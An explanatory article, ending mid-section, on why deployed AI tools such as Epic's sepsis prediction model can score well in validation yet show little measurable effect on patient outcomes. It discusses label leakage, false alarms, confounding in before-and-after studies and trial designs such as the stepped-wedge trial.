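# Why deployed AI tools can score well on tests and show no measurable effect on outcomes

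## From a good score to a better outcome: the steps between

Developers usually evaluate an AI tool before anyone relies on it. They give a model exam questions, or run it on old hospital records, and count how often it is right. The hospitals, police forces and schools that adopt the tool want fewer deaths, fewer crimes or more graduates. Some tools have scored well on tests, but careful trials of their use then found no detectable change in the outcomes their buyers wanted to improve.

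One such case is a trial in Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 52 of 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) to receive an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. Officers with the assistant wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans, but treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients of officers without it. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Nairobi officer says the same tool helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Her account is compatible with the trial's result, because a tool can help one child and still leave the failure rate among thousands of patients about the same.

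The concern extends well beyond medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, warns that laboratory tests often overestimate how useful a system will be in practice. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law in which systems scored well but proved disappointing in use. They chose the cases to illustrate this gap, so the collection cannot show how common it is.

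### Benchmarks, process measures and outcomes

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which researchers score a model while nobody relies on its answers. Validation on stored records provides the same kind of evidence, since it changes no patient's care. The meaning of a score depends on which items are in the set. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, sorted 18,707 consumer health questions from six benchmarks and found that 5.5% concerned the management of chronic disease, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. They claim only that the scores give no evidence about whether models do worse on the missing topics.

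An outcome is the result a tool's adopters want to change, such as deaths or graduations. A process measure records something people do to try to change it. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists the percentage of people with diabetes who had their blood sugar tested and controlled as a process measure, and the percentage of patients who died as a result of surgery as an outcome measure. In a school, a counsellor's meeting with a struggling student is part of the process, and the student's diploma is the outcome.

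Medicine has been misled by intermediate measures before. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, recall that clinical trials before the 1990s relied heavily on surrogate endpoints, such as the concentration of a substance in the blood, until reformers pressed for results that patients would notice. They argue that medical AI is now repeating the mistake with diagnosis and prognosis. Process measures are still useful because outcomes have many causes that doctors don't control, as AHRQ's guide points out. Those causes can hide a real improvement in care, but a process measure at least shows which step the improvement reached.

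### The chain

A good score leads to a better outcome only if the model is right about local people, its output contains something the user did not know, the user sees it and acts, and the action works. A study must then be able to detect the improvement. Methodologists worked out much of this for medical tests long before the current wave of AI. In *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012) traced the path from a test's accuracy to the change in treatment and then to how well that treatment works. A test meant to help by improving decisions must change treatment to have any benefit, but a change in treatment does not guarantee that patients get better.

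Accuracy is hard to summarize. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software, supplies a model that scores hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the model's second version at four US health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

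To know how many alerts to believe, a nurse needs two other figures: the sensitivity (the share of true cases that the model flags) and the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that point to a true case). At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged hospital encounters were sepsis cases. The health system with the best AUROC, 0.92, had a positive predictive value of 20%. One with an AUROC of 0.85 had a positive predictive value of 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

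An accurate alert may also arrive after clinicians already suspect the condition. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the first version of Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 when every score up to discharge was counted. It fell to 0.62 when only scores from before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis were counted, and to 0.47, no better than chance, when only scores from before staff had ordered any test or treatment suggesting they suspected sepsis were counted. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from scores produced after clinicians' suspicion was already in the record. Wong and colleagues ran a similar check on the second version and found that the AUROC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90, so this weakness is not inevitable.

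The next step is uptake, which here means that someone reads the output and acts on it. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates three events that hospital records often do not distinguish: the recommendation enters the clinician's thinking, the clinician decides, and the patient receives the treatment. Installing the software does not establish that anyone looked at it. A treatment that matches the recommendation does not show influence either, since the clinician might have chosen it unaided. Low adherence is not always bad, because an override can correct a model's mistake.

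The effect of an AI tool may also depend on who receives its advice. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reviewed ten studies of AI tools, including a trial of software that prompted clinicians to offer preventive drugs against HIV. In that trial, 6% of patients began preventive care with the prompts and 4.5% without them, a difference that chance could explain. The prompts seemed to work better for clinicians who already treated people with HIV.

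*Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* observes that a test with 99% accuracy may still do nothing for patients, even if the clinician acts on the result, when no effective treatment exists. The extra cases a new test finds may also differ from the ones doctors already knew how to treat. Staub and colleagues give the example of magnetic resonance imaging of the breast, which finds additional patches of cancer that conventional imaging misses. Surgeons often respond with more extensive operations, but when that paper was written nobody was sure whether the women benefited. Similarly, a school that can predict who will drop out also needs a way to keep those students enrolled.

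### A worked example with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. Of 10,000 patients, 700 have a dangerous condition, and without the tool 98 of them (14%) die.

| Step | Invented figure | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 7% of 10,000 | 700 |
| The tool detects the case | 80% | 560 |
| Staff had not already recognized it | 25% | 140 |
| Staff act on the alert | 50% | 70 |
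| The patient would otherwise have died | 14% | 9.8 |
| Earlier treatment prevents the death | 20% | about 2 |

With a detector that most hospitals would call strong, deaths fall by 2% (0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.02), from 98 to about 96.

The steps multiply, and the detection rate has the least room to improve, so a developer who works only on that rate can add little benefit. A model that caught every case would prevent about 2.5 deaths instead of 2. Getting staff to act on every useful alert would double the benefit, and so would a model that flagged half of its cases before staff noticed them.

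The example leaves out false alarms. If one alert in five were correct, the 560 true alerts would come with 2,240 false ones, and after that many false alarms staff might well act on fewer than half of the true alerts. The example also assumes that overlooked patients have the same risk of death as the others. They may be milder cases, which would explain why staff overlooked them, or they may be sicker because of the delay.

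### What a study can detect

Two deaths in 10,000 patients is well within the normal variation between seasons, so it matters how researchers make the comparison. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. Researchers testing tools for staff often randomize clinicians, wards or schools instead of individual patients or students (a cluster-randomized trial), because a doctor who learns from the tool with one patient will carry that knowledge to the next.

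The standard measure in such a trial is the intention-to-treat effect, the difference in outcomes between the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not people used the tool. Counting only the people who used it can bias the result, because people who choose to use a tool differ from people who do not. In a non-randomized study that Jain and colleagues reviewed, treatment success for urinary infections rose from 75% to 80% in practices with an AI tool, and from 75% to 83% among confirmed users. The extra three points may come from using the tool or from other differences between doctors who take up new software and those who do not.

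A study's single best estimate of an effect is rarely enough without a measure of its uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. Medical trials often report the effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an event with the tool divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds with the tool, which is the better result when the event is bad.

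Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. A trial of the invented tool above would need nearly four million patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting its 2% reduction in deaths.

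Crude and adjusted results can also disagree. A crude comparison uses the raw rates, while an adjusted one uses a statistical model to account for differences in place, time or patients. The Kenyan failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), but after adjustment for clinic and clinician the odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), which leans in the assistant's favour. The two groups' patients were distributed differently across 16 clinics, so the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics. Adjustment is more trustworthy when researchers choose the method before they see the results, and it can correct only for recorded differences.

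### Three meanings of "no measurable effect"

A null result, one statistically compatible with no effect, can occur in quite different situations, and people who report on AI trials often fail to distinguish them.

Sometimes a tool has no effect, or one too small to be useful. To support that conclusion, a study needs an interval narrow enough to exclude a useful benefit. Jain and colleagues describe a trial of software that searched health records for signs of dementia. Clinicians newly diagnosed dementia in 10.3% of patients with the software and 12.4% without it. The interval for the odds ratio, 0.63 to 1.11, allows at most a small increase in diagnoses. Clinicians did not assess more patients with the software either. When it was paired with a questionnaire for patients, the diagnosis rate was 15.4%, so the software's flag alone seems not to have been enough to prompt action.

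Other trials were too small to show whether the tool helped. Among 184 children in an asthma trial from the same review, 12% had a flare-up when their clinicians used an AI tool and 15% when they did not. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.37 to 1.96, so the tool may have cut the odds of a flare-up by more than half or nearly doubled them. The trial therefore does not prove that AI fails to help children with asthma, and a larger one is needed to find out.

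A tool may also show no benefit because what people do without it already works well. In a physiotherapy trial in the review, about 55% of patients improved by their own overall rating, whether or not their therapists had an AI tool that drew on earlier, similar cases. The patients without it still received ordinary physiotherapy, and the therapists who had it used it mainly to reinforce what they already did. The interval was wide here too, so this trial partly shares the asthma trial's problem. A tool that shows no benefit over good care might still help where care is worse. Agweyu and colleagues raise that possibility about their own trial, since regular audits and peer review already kept standards high in the clinics they studied.

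Some deployed tools do change outcomes. If the four percentages in the invented example are 90, 60, 80 and 30, all plausible values, the tool prevents about 13 of the 98 deaths. Real tools have succeeded at the early steps in randomized trials. In one trial that Jain and colleagues reviewed, AI analysis of heart tracings raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients, though a diagnosis does not necessarily lead to a longer life. Across their ten studies, they found that accuracy did not consistently lead to better health, and they found no common cause for the failures. Each tool therefore needs its own test of whether a good score leads to a better outcome.

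## The Epic Sepsis Model: a hospital alert that was less accurate than claimed

Sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure, affects about 1.7 million US adults each year, according to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's notice *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, and patients who get antibiotics sooner tend to survive more often. Sepsis is hard to recognize because early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat also occur in many milder illnesses.

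Rushing treatment can also cause harm. In a talk to Ohio hospitals, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi (2021) recalled that a 2007 push for faster antibiotics in pneumonia had led to misdiagnoses and overuse of the drugs. To be useful, an alert therefore has to be right often enough that staff don't end up treating everyone.

Many hospitals used to screen patients for sepsis with a short checklist of signs of inflammation, known as the SIRS criteria. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) notes that a patient can meet those criteria simply by being pregnant or in labour, and says Epic built its model to find more true cases with fewer alarms. The first version, released in 2018, calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes by adding up weighted information from the patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses.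 Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model came as part of health record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems already used. When the first independent validation appeared in June 2021, Epic had 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Until then, hospitals had relied on Epic's internal documents and on results the company had reported jointly with some health systems.

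### The Michigan validation

Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published that first independent test as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted sepsis in 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%), using a definition that combined federal surveillance criteria with diagnostic codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure. Epic's documents had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The Michigan researchers found 0.63 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

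The hospital had set the alert to fire at a score of 6 or higher, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. At that threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations and missed 1,709 cases of sepsis. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

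The positive predictive value is 843 divided by 6,971, or about 12%. A patient picked at random had a 7% chance of sepsis, so an alert added fairly little information. Epic's materials gave a positive predictive value of 16%, according to Tarabichi, so a hospital that read them would have expected mostly false alarms. The number of missed cases was more surprising, because a model that really had an AUROC of 0.8 would typically catch more than half of the cases with that many false alarms, and this one caught a third.

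The model flagged 843 septic patients, 660 of whom had received timely antibiotics. An alert had most to offer the other 183, who made up 7% of all septic patients at Michigan (0.33 × 0.22). Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to reach one of them. The comparable share in the previous section's invented example was 20%, the cases that the tool detected before staff had recognized them. The 7% doesn't account for whether staff would have acted on an alert.

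Epic interpreted the 183 patients differently, arguing in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model would probably have identified them in live use, when staff might otherwise have missed them. That many patients in under a year at one hospital is not a trivial number, if staff respond to the alerts. But staff may have suspected sepsis even in patients who received antibiotics late, and the count does not show how long before treatment the alert came.

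The company also objected that Michigan's threshold was low, saying it would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses need a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would then have missed more. Changing the threshold would also not improve the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic had a stronger argument that a hospital must analyse and tune the model on its own patients before relying on it, and Epic supplied software for doing so. If that is right, accuracy figures from a few other health systems were never a good guide to how the model would perform for the next buyer.

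### How a model can learn what doctors already suspect

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. Singh objected that a model developed this way predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognize, at about the time they recognize it. If clinicians overlook a case and nobody bills for it, the patient is counted as not having sepsis, so missing the case doesn't lower the model's measured accuracy.

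Timing can inflate a model's measured accuracy even under a better definition. In a hypothetical case, a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders a blood culture, then starts antibiotics at three. The model's score jumps at half past three, partly because the antibiotic order is now in the record. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at four. If a validation counts any score from before four o'clock, the model appears to give half an hour's warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis ninety minutes before the score jumped. Researchers use the term label leakage when a model's inputs already contain traces of the answer it is supposed to predict.

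At the same hospital, Kamran and colleagues found that in 85% of septic hospitalizations, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Blood culture orders had the largest effect on the model's measured accuracy. When the researchers counted only scores from before staff ordered a culture, the AUROC was 0.53. Doctors order a culture when they suspect an infection in the blood, so the order itself is a strong clue. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the work, said she suspects that the model's input data unintentionally reflect such suspicions.

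Epic's AUROC fell when the researchers left out later scores partly because the record contains less information early in a hospital stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To separate this effect from leakage, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no information about clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they excluded scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Perhaps a little over half of Epic's drop, then, came from the harder task. The rest is what one would expect if Epic's model relied on information about clinicians' orders.

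### A better second version, and still too many alerts

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis that did not exist when the company developed the first model, according to its statement in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review).

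The new version outperformed the old one at every site in Wong and colleagues' 2026 validation, which covered 227,091 encounters. They ran the old version silently on the same patients, and its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. In the cases it caught, the new version crossed the alert threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first relevant order, depending on the site. But more than 100 health care organizations still used the original in August 2025, when 95 were using the new version.

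In a 2026 meta-analysis, researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, pooled 22 outside validations of several Epic tools. They found an AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range of uncertainty that Epic had given for its own figure, as TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reported. Epic replied, accurately, that most of the studies tested first-generation models and that the new sepsis model had better results. Those better results don't apply to hospitals that still use the original model.

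Better ranking has not solved the problem of false alarms either. At the thresholds Wong and colleagues tested, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. This is much worse than the positive predictive values of 13% to 26% suggest, because those values count each hospital stay only once, no matter how many times the alert fires.

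Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, showed how much the model's measured accuracy depends on the method of evaluation. They studied 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals, where the second version of the model was running without showing its scores to staff. They first evaluated it in the usual way, with one score per stay, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86. Then they checked, for each hour of each stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

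The usual method makes the model look more accurate than it is. It ignores false alarms that a septic patient set off earlier in the stay, and it gives patients without sepsis little time to set off any, since half of them left within five hours. The hourly figure also has a drawback, since it depends on the length of the window. It may also understate the accuracy a well-prepared hospital would get, because the Boston hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients. All four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had done so, and their AUROC for individual predictions over 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85.

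When alerts are too frequent, hospitals often silence the system for some hours after each one, as Wong and colleagues recommend. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to guessing. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm first, so silencing the system to reduce interruptions may delay useful warnings.

### Why the same model does better in some hospitals

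A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that the first version of the model was less accurate in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested this was because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very ill patient's other problems.

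The second version shows a similar pattern. It performed best at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and worst at Michigan, where most of it began later in the stay. Michigan was also at a disadvantage because 30% of its septic patients had no reliable score before sepsis set in. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available.

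A high AUROC may partly reflect easy comparisons. At Emory and MetroHealth, the typical patient without sepsis left after about five hours, and it is easy to rank a patient on a brief emergency visit below one with a severe infection. The Boston data also suggest this. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.87 among patients under 34, but 0.75 among those over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases.

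The newer definition also depends partly on what doctors do. Under Sepsis-3, as researchers apply it to records, a patient counts as septic only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study therefore contains no untreated cases, which are the ones where an alert could help most. A live alert might also prompt the orders that later confirm it, but this is a smaller concern because they found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to the new version.

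### A randomized study in Cleveland

All these studies evaluate the model itself. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested whether patients fare better when staff can see its alerts. They used the model's first version in MetroHealth's emergency department, and Epic's only role was to supply information about it. They first ran the model for nine months with its alerts hidden from staff. It would have fired fewer than 12 times a day and, in 54% of cases, before the patient received antibiotics, so there was at least some room to treat patients sooner.

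From August to December 2019, the last digit of a patient's identification number determined whether staff would see an alert. For half of the patients, a flag appeared on the department's tracking board and an emergency pharmacist received a message. For the others, the system recorded the alert but showed it to nobody. The pharmacist's role included ordering blood tests, antibiotics and fluids, according to Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Pharmacist sepsis notification system improves patient outcomes*.

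The analysis covered 598 patients, 285 with visible alerts and 313 without. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5. Differences this large would rarely occur by chance. Staff gave antibiotics to about the same share of patients in both groups, so the faster treatment did not come from treating more people.

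Patients care about days alive and out of hospital, but this measure combines survival with time spent in hospital. In the separate results that Tarabichi presented, 6.0% of the alert group and 9.9% of the others died within 28 days. The odds ratio calculated from those counts is about 0.58, with an interval of roughly 0.31 to 1.07. The study, with 598 patients, was too small to show whether the alerts prevented a large share of the deaths or none of them.

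It is also hard to say how much of the benefit came from the model, because patients with alerts got both a prediction and a pharmacist's attention. The median wait between a doctor's order for antibiotics and the first dose also fell, from 0.7 hours to 0.4. A prediction can add little once the doctor has decided to treat, so the pharmacist probably deserves much of the credit. A cruder trigger that alerted the same pharmacist might have worked as well. To test this, a trial would need a group in which the pharmacist responded to the old checklist.

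Results from one emergency department cannot show what would happen elsewhere, least of all on the wards of a hospital like Michigan's. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by another team in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no faster with Epic's model. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine studies of deployed systems, including this one, and concluded that benefit seems to depend as much on how hospitals route and act on alerts as on how well the model ranks patients. MetroHealth had spent about two years preparing, and its staff helped design the alert.

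Tarabichi told Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* that his study tested whether physicians do better with the model, whereas a validation measures how well the model itself performs. His result shows that even a mediocre model can be useful as part of a well-organized response, but it does not support the accuracy claim on which hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model. Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83 measured how well the scores matched sepsis that clinicians had recognized, but hospitals needed to know how well the scores would identify patients whom nobody had recognized yet. At Michigan, much of the gap between the promise and any possible benefit existed before nurses opened any alerts.

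## Sepsis alerts and deaths: how the answer depends on the study design

The randomized study at MetroHealth was too small to show whether a sepsis alert prevents deaths. Much larger studies have reported between 5% and a third fewer deaths with alerts. Only one of these randomly assigned where staff would see the alert, and its alert used a simple rule, not machine learning.

### Answered and unanswered alerts

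TREWS (Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System) is a machine-learning program that Suchi Saria and colleagues developed at Johns Hopkins University. About 2,000 clinicians at five hospital sites used it over two years, in more than 760,000 encounters, according to Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*. The headline figure compares patients with sepsis who all had an alert. Those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours died in hospital about 18% less often than the others.

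A hospital deciding whether to buy the program needs to compare patients treated with it to patients treated without it. The TREWS comparison shows at most that a quick response to an alert is better than a slow one, and even that is uncertain, because clinicians don't choose at random which alerts to answer quickly. They can quickly confirm sepsis in a feverish patient with an obvious infection. They may be unsure for hours about a frail patient whose only symptom is confusion, and that patient may be more likely to die whatever they do. Clinicians on a well-staffed ward will also answer alerts sooner and look after their patients better in other ways.

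An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose an alert has no effect on deaths among 1,000 patients with sepsis. Half have typical symptoms, and 10% of them die. The other half have confusing symptoms, and 20% die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for patients with typical symptoms and 40% of the alerts for the rest. The promptly confirmed group has 600 patients and 80 deaths (13.3%), while the other group has 400 patients and 70 deaths (17.5%). Mortality is therefore 24% lower in the promptly confirmed group, even though the alert had no effect. Adjusting for recorded severity would shrink the difference, but a doctor's uncertainty about a diagnosis is hard to find in a medical record.

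TREWS may still have saved lives. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts, a far higher share than for many hospital alerts, and treatment began nearly two hours sooner when they responded quickly. But Saria also founded the company that sells the program. Mark Sendak, who works on a similar system at Duke University, praised the research to Scientific American and said he hoped for more studies guided by outside partners with no stake in the results.

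### Before and after in San Diego

A before-and-after study compares patients with and without an alert, but the two groups come from different months. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluated COMPOSER, a model that two emergency departments at UC San Diego began using in December 2022. In earlier tests, it had an AUROC of about 0.94 in emergency departments. To limit false alarms, it labels a case "indeterminate" when the patient's data differ too much from its training data.

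The researchers compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the switch with 1,152 from the five months after it. They reported that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower with the alert (interval 0.3 to 3.5), equivalent to 22 lives. The observed death rate fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The rest of the reported benefit comes from a statistical model, fitted to the earlier months, which predicted that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alert. Comparing the two observed rates directly gives an interval from a fall of about 2.7 points to a rise of about 1.1, so the result's statistical significance depends on the model's prediction.

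It made sense to use a forecast because the five months with the alert were mostly winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. The forecast accounted for season, COVID-19, crowding, age and other illnesses, but it was based on less than two years of data, which included only two winters, both during the pandemic. Both departments started using the alert on the same day, so there was no comparison group to show whether the predicted rise would have happened without it. Mortality fell significantly at one of the two hospitals but not at the other.

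The alert may also have changed which patients counted as septic, because the study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt staff to order both. The departments recorded about 7.2 septic patients a day before the switch and 7.9 a day after it, while deaths among those patients stayed at roughly 0.75 a day. If winter brought more genuine cases, a steady number of deaths would be an improvement. If staff were treating and recording milder infections, the death rate would have fallen without any lives saved. The typical patient's organ function at onset was no better or worse after the switch, which counts somewhat against the milder-infections explanation.

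In *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (2021), Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues raised the same suspicion about earlier before-and-after studies of sepsis programmes. Many had reported large falls in mortality after modest improvements in treatment, as one would expect if earlier detection had added mild cases to the count. In San Diego, the share of patients who received the full recommended set of tests and treatments rose from 48% to 53%.

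The share of patients recorded as having sepsis can change a lot even when the number of true cases does not. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* reports that the share of hospital stays with a sepsis diagnosis code rose from 2.62% to 4.48% after an AI system was introduced, while a separate estimate of true cases stayed at about 9.2% of stays. If none of the additional coded patients died, the death rate among coded patients would have dropped by about 40% with no change in care. Counting deaths among all admitted patients avoids this problem.

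### A fall too large to credit to the alert

A 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, counted deaths among all inpatients. It covers 101,138 encounters at one health system that made Epic's sepsis model visible to clinicians on 21 August 2024. Over the next four months, 1.21% of patients died in hospital, compared with the 1.82% that models trained on the earlier records had predicted.

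That is a one-third drop in deaths from all causes. Sepsis contributes to about one in three US hospital deaths, according to Scientific American, so to cause that drop the alert would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis. This would be hard to believe of any alert, and especially of this one, because Wong and colleagues found that even its updated version produces mostly false alarms.

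Healthier patients would explain the results better. Long stays, antibiotic use and sepsis itself all became less common in the same four months. The number of encounters also fell from about 195 a day to 111, so either the hospital was admitting different patients or the way encounters were counted had changed. The period with the alert ended on 26 December, before the worst of the winter, whereas the comparison period included a full winter. If the researchers extracted their data soon after that date, they may have missed patients who were still in hospital, and very long stays are more likely than short ones to end in death. The prediction of 1.82% could account for such changes only to the extent that they appeared in the data used to make it.

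### Deaths were already falling in England

Even with a stable mix of patients, mortality may already have been falling before a hospital introduced an alert. Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, examined four trusts, the organizations that run public hospitals in England. They used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend in deaths before a change and tests whether deaths afterwards departed from it. If mortality had been falling by 2% a year for five years, another 2% fall in the year of the alert would not count as a benefit.

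Deaths among patients with serious infections fell in all four trusts. After Honeyford and colleagues adjusted for earlier trends, the mix of patients and patterns of admission, the fall linked to digital alerts remained statistically significant in only one. A before-and-after comparison without these adjustments would have shown an apparent benefit in all four.

An earlier paper from the project, *Digital innovation in healthcare*, covered 718,000 patients between 2010 and 2020. Three of the trusts had introduced a sepsis screening tool, one on paper, and the fourth had introduced electronic records without a sepsis tool. Before adjustment, the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after these changes. After adjustment for trends, the fall remained significant at two of the three trusts with a screening tool. The later analysis may have found only one such trust because it covered only digital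 alerts, or because the researchers adjusted for more.

The adjusted results don't prove that alerts failed in the other trusts. A gradual benefit is hard to distinguish from a trend already under way. The alerts also used simple algorithms. In interviews, staff described conditions that made alerts more useful, such as having a 24-hour emergency outreach team and no competing alert systems. So the trusts' results may have differed because the alerts worked better in some trusts than in others.

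### The stepped-wedge design

Before 2024, randomized trials of sepsis alerts were small and their results conflicted. Arabi and colleagues cite two trials of electronic screening in intensive care, with 442 and 417 patients, that found no benefit. They also cite a trial of 142 patients in which a machine-learning alert cut hospital mortality by 12.4 percentage points, a difference of about nine deaths. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial in a single emergency department that measured how quickly patients received antibiotics. With a machine-learning alert, 68% received them within an hour, compared with 60% under standard care.

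SCREEN, a trial published in JAMA, covered 60,055 patients admitted to ordinary wards in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. It was more than a hundred times as large as any of the three intensive-care trials. The alert fired when a patient had two of three signs within 12 hours: low blood pressure, fast breathing and an altered mental state. Because this rule can be applied by hand, the trial tests whether electronic sepsis alerts can save lives, but not whether machine learning improves them.

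The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, a form of cluster-randomized trial in which every group starts without the tool and all cross over to it at randomly ordered dates. They divided 45 wards into nine sets of five. For the first two months, the alert ran silently everywhere, recording which patients met the rule but telling no one. The researchers then made it visible on one set of wards, and added another set at each later step. The schedule looked like this:

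| Wards | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Periods 4 to 9 | Period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five | silent | visible | visible | visible | visible |
| Second five | silent | silent | visible | visible | visible |
| Last five | silent | silent | silent | silent | visible |

The other six sets of wards crossed over one at a time between periods 4 and 9.

In any period from the second to the ninth, researchers can compare wards that have the visible alert with wards that don't, so both groups are observed at the same time of year. They can also compare each ward with its own past, which removes lasting differences between, say, a cancer ward and a surgical one. The design suits hospitals that want the alert everywhere eventually and can train only a few wards at a time.

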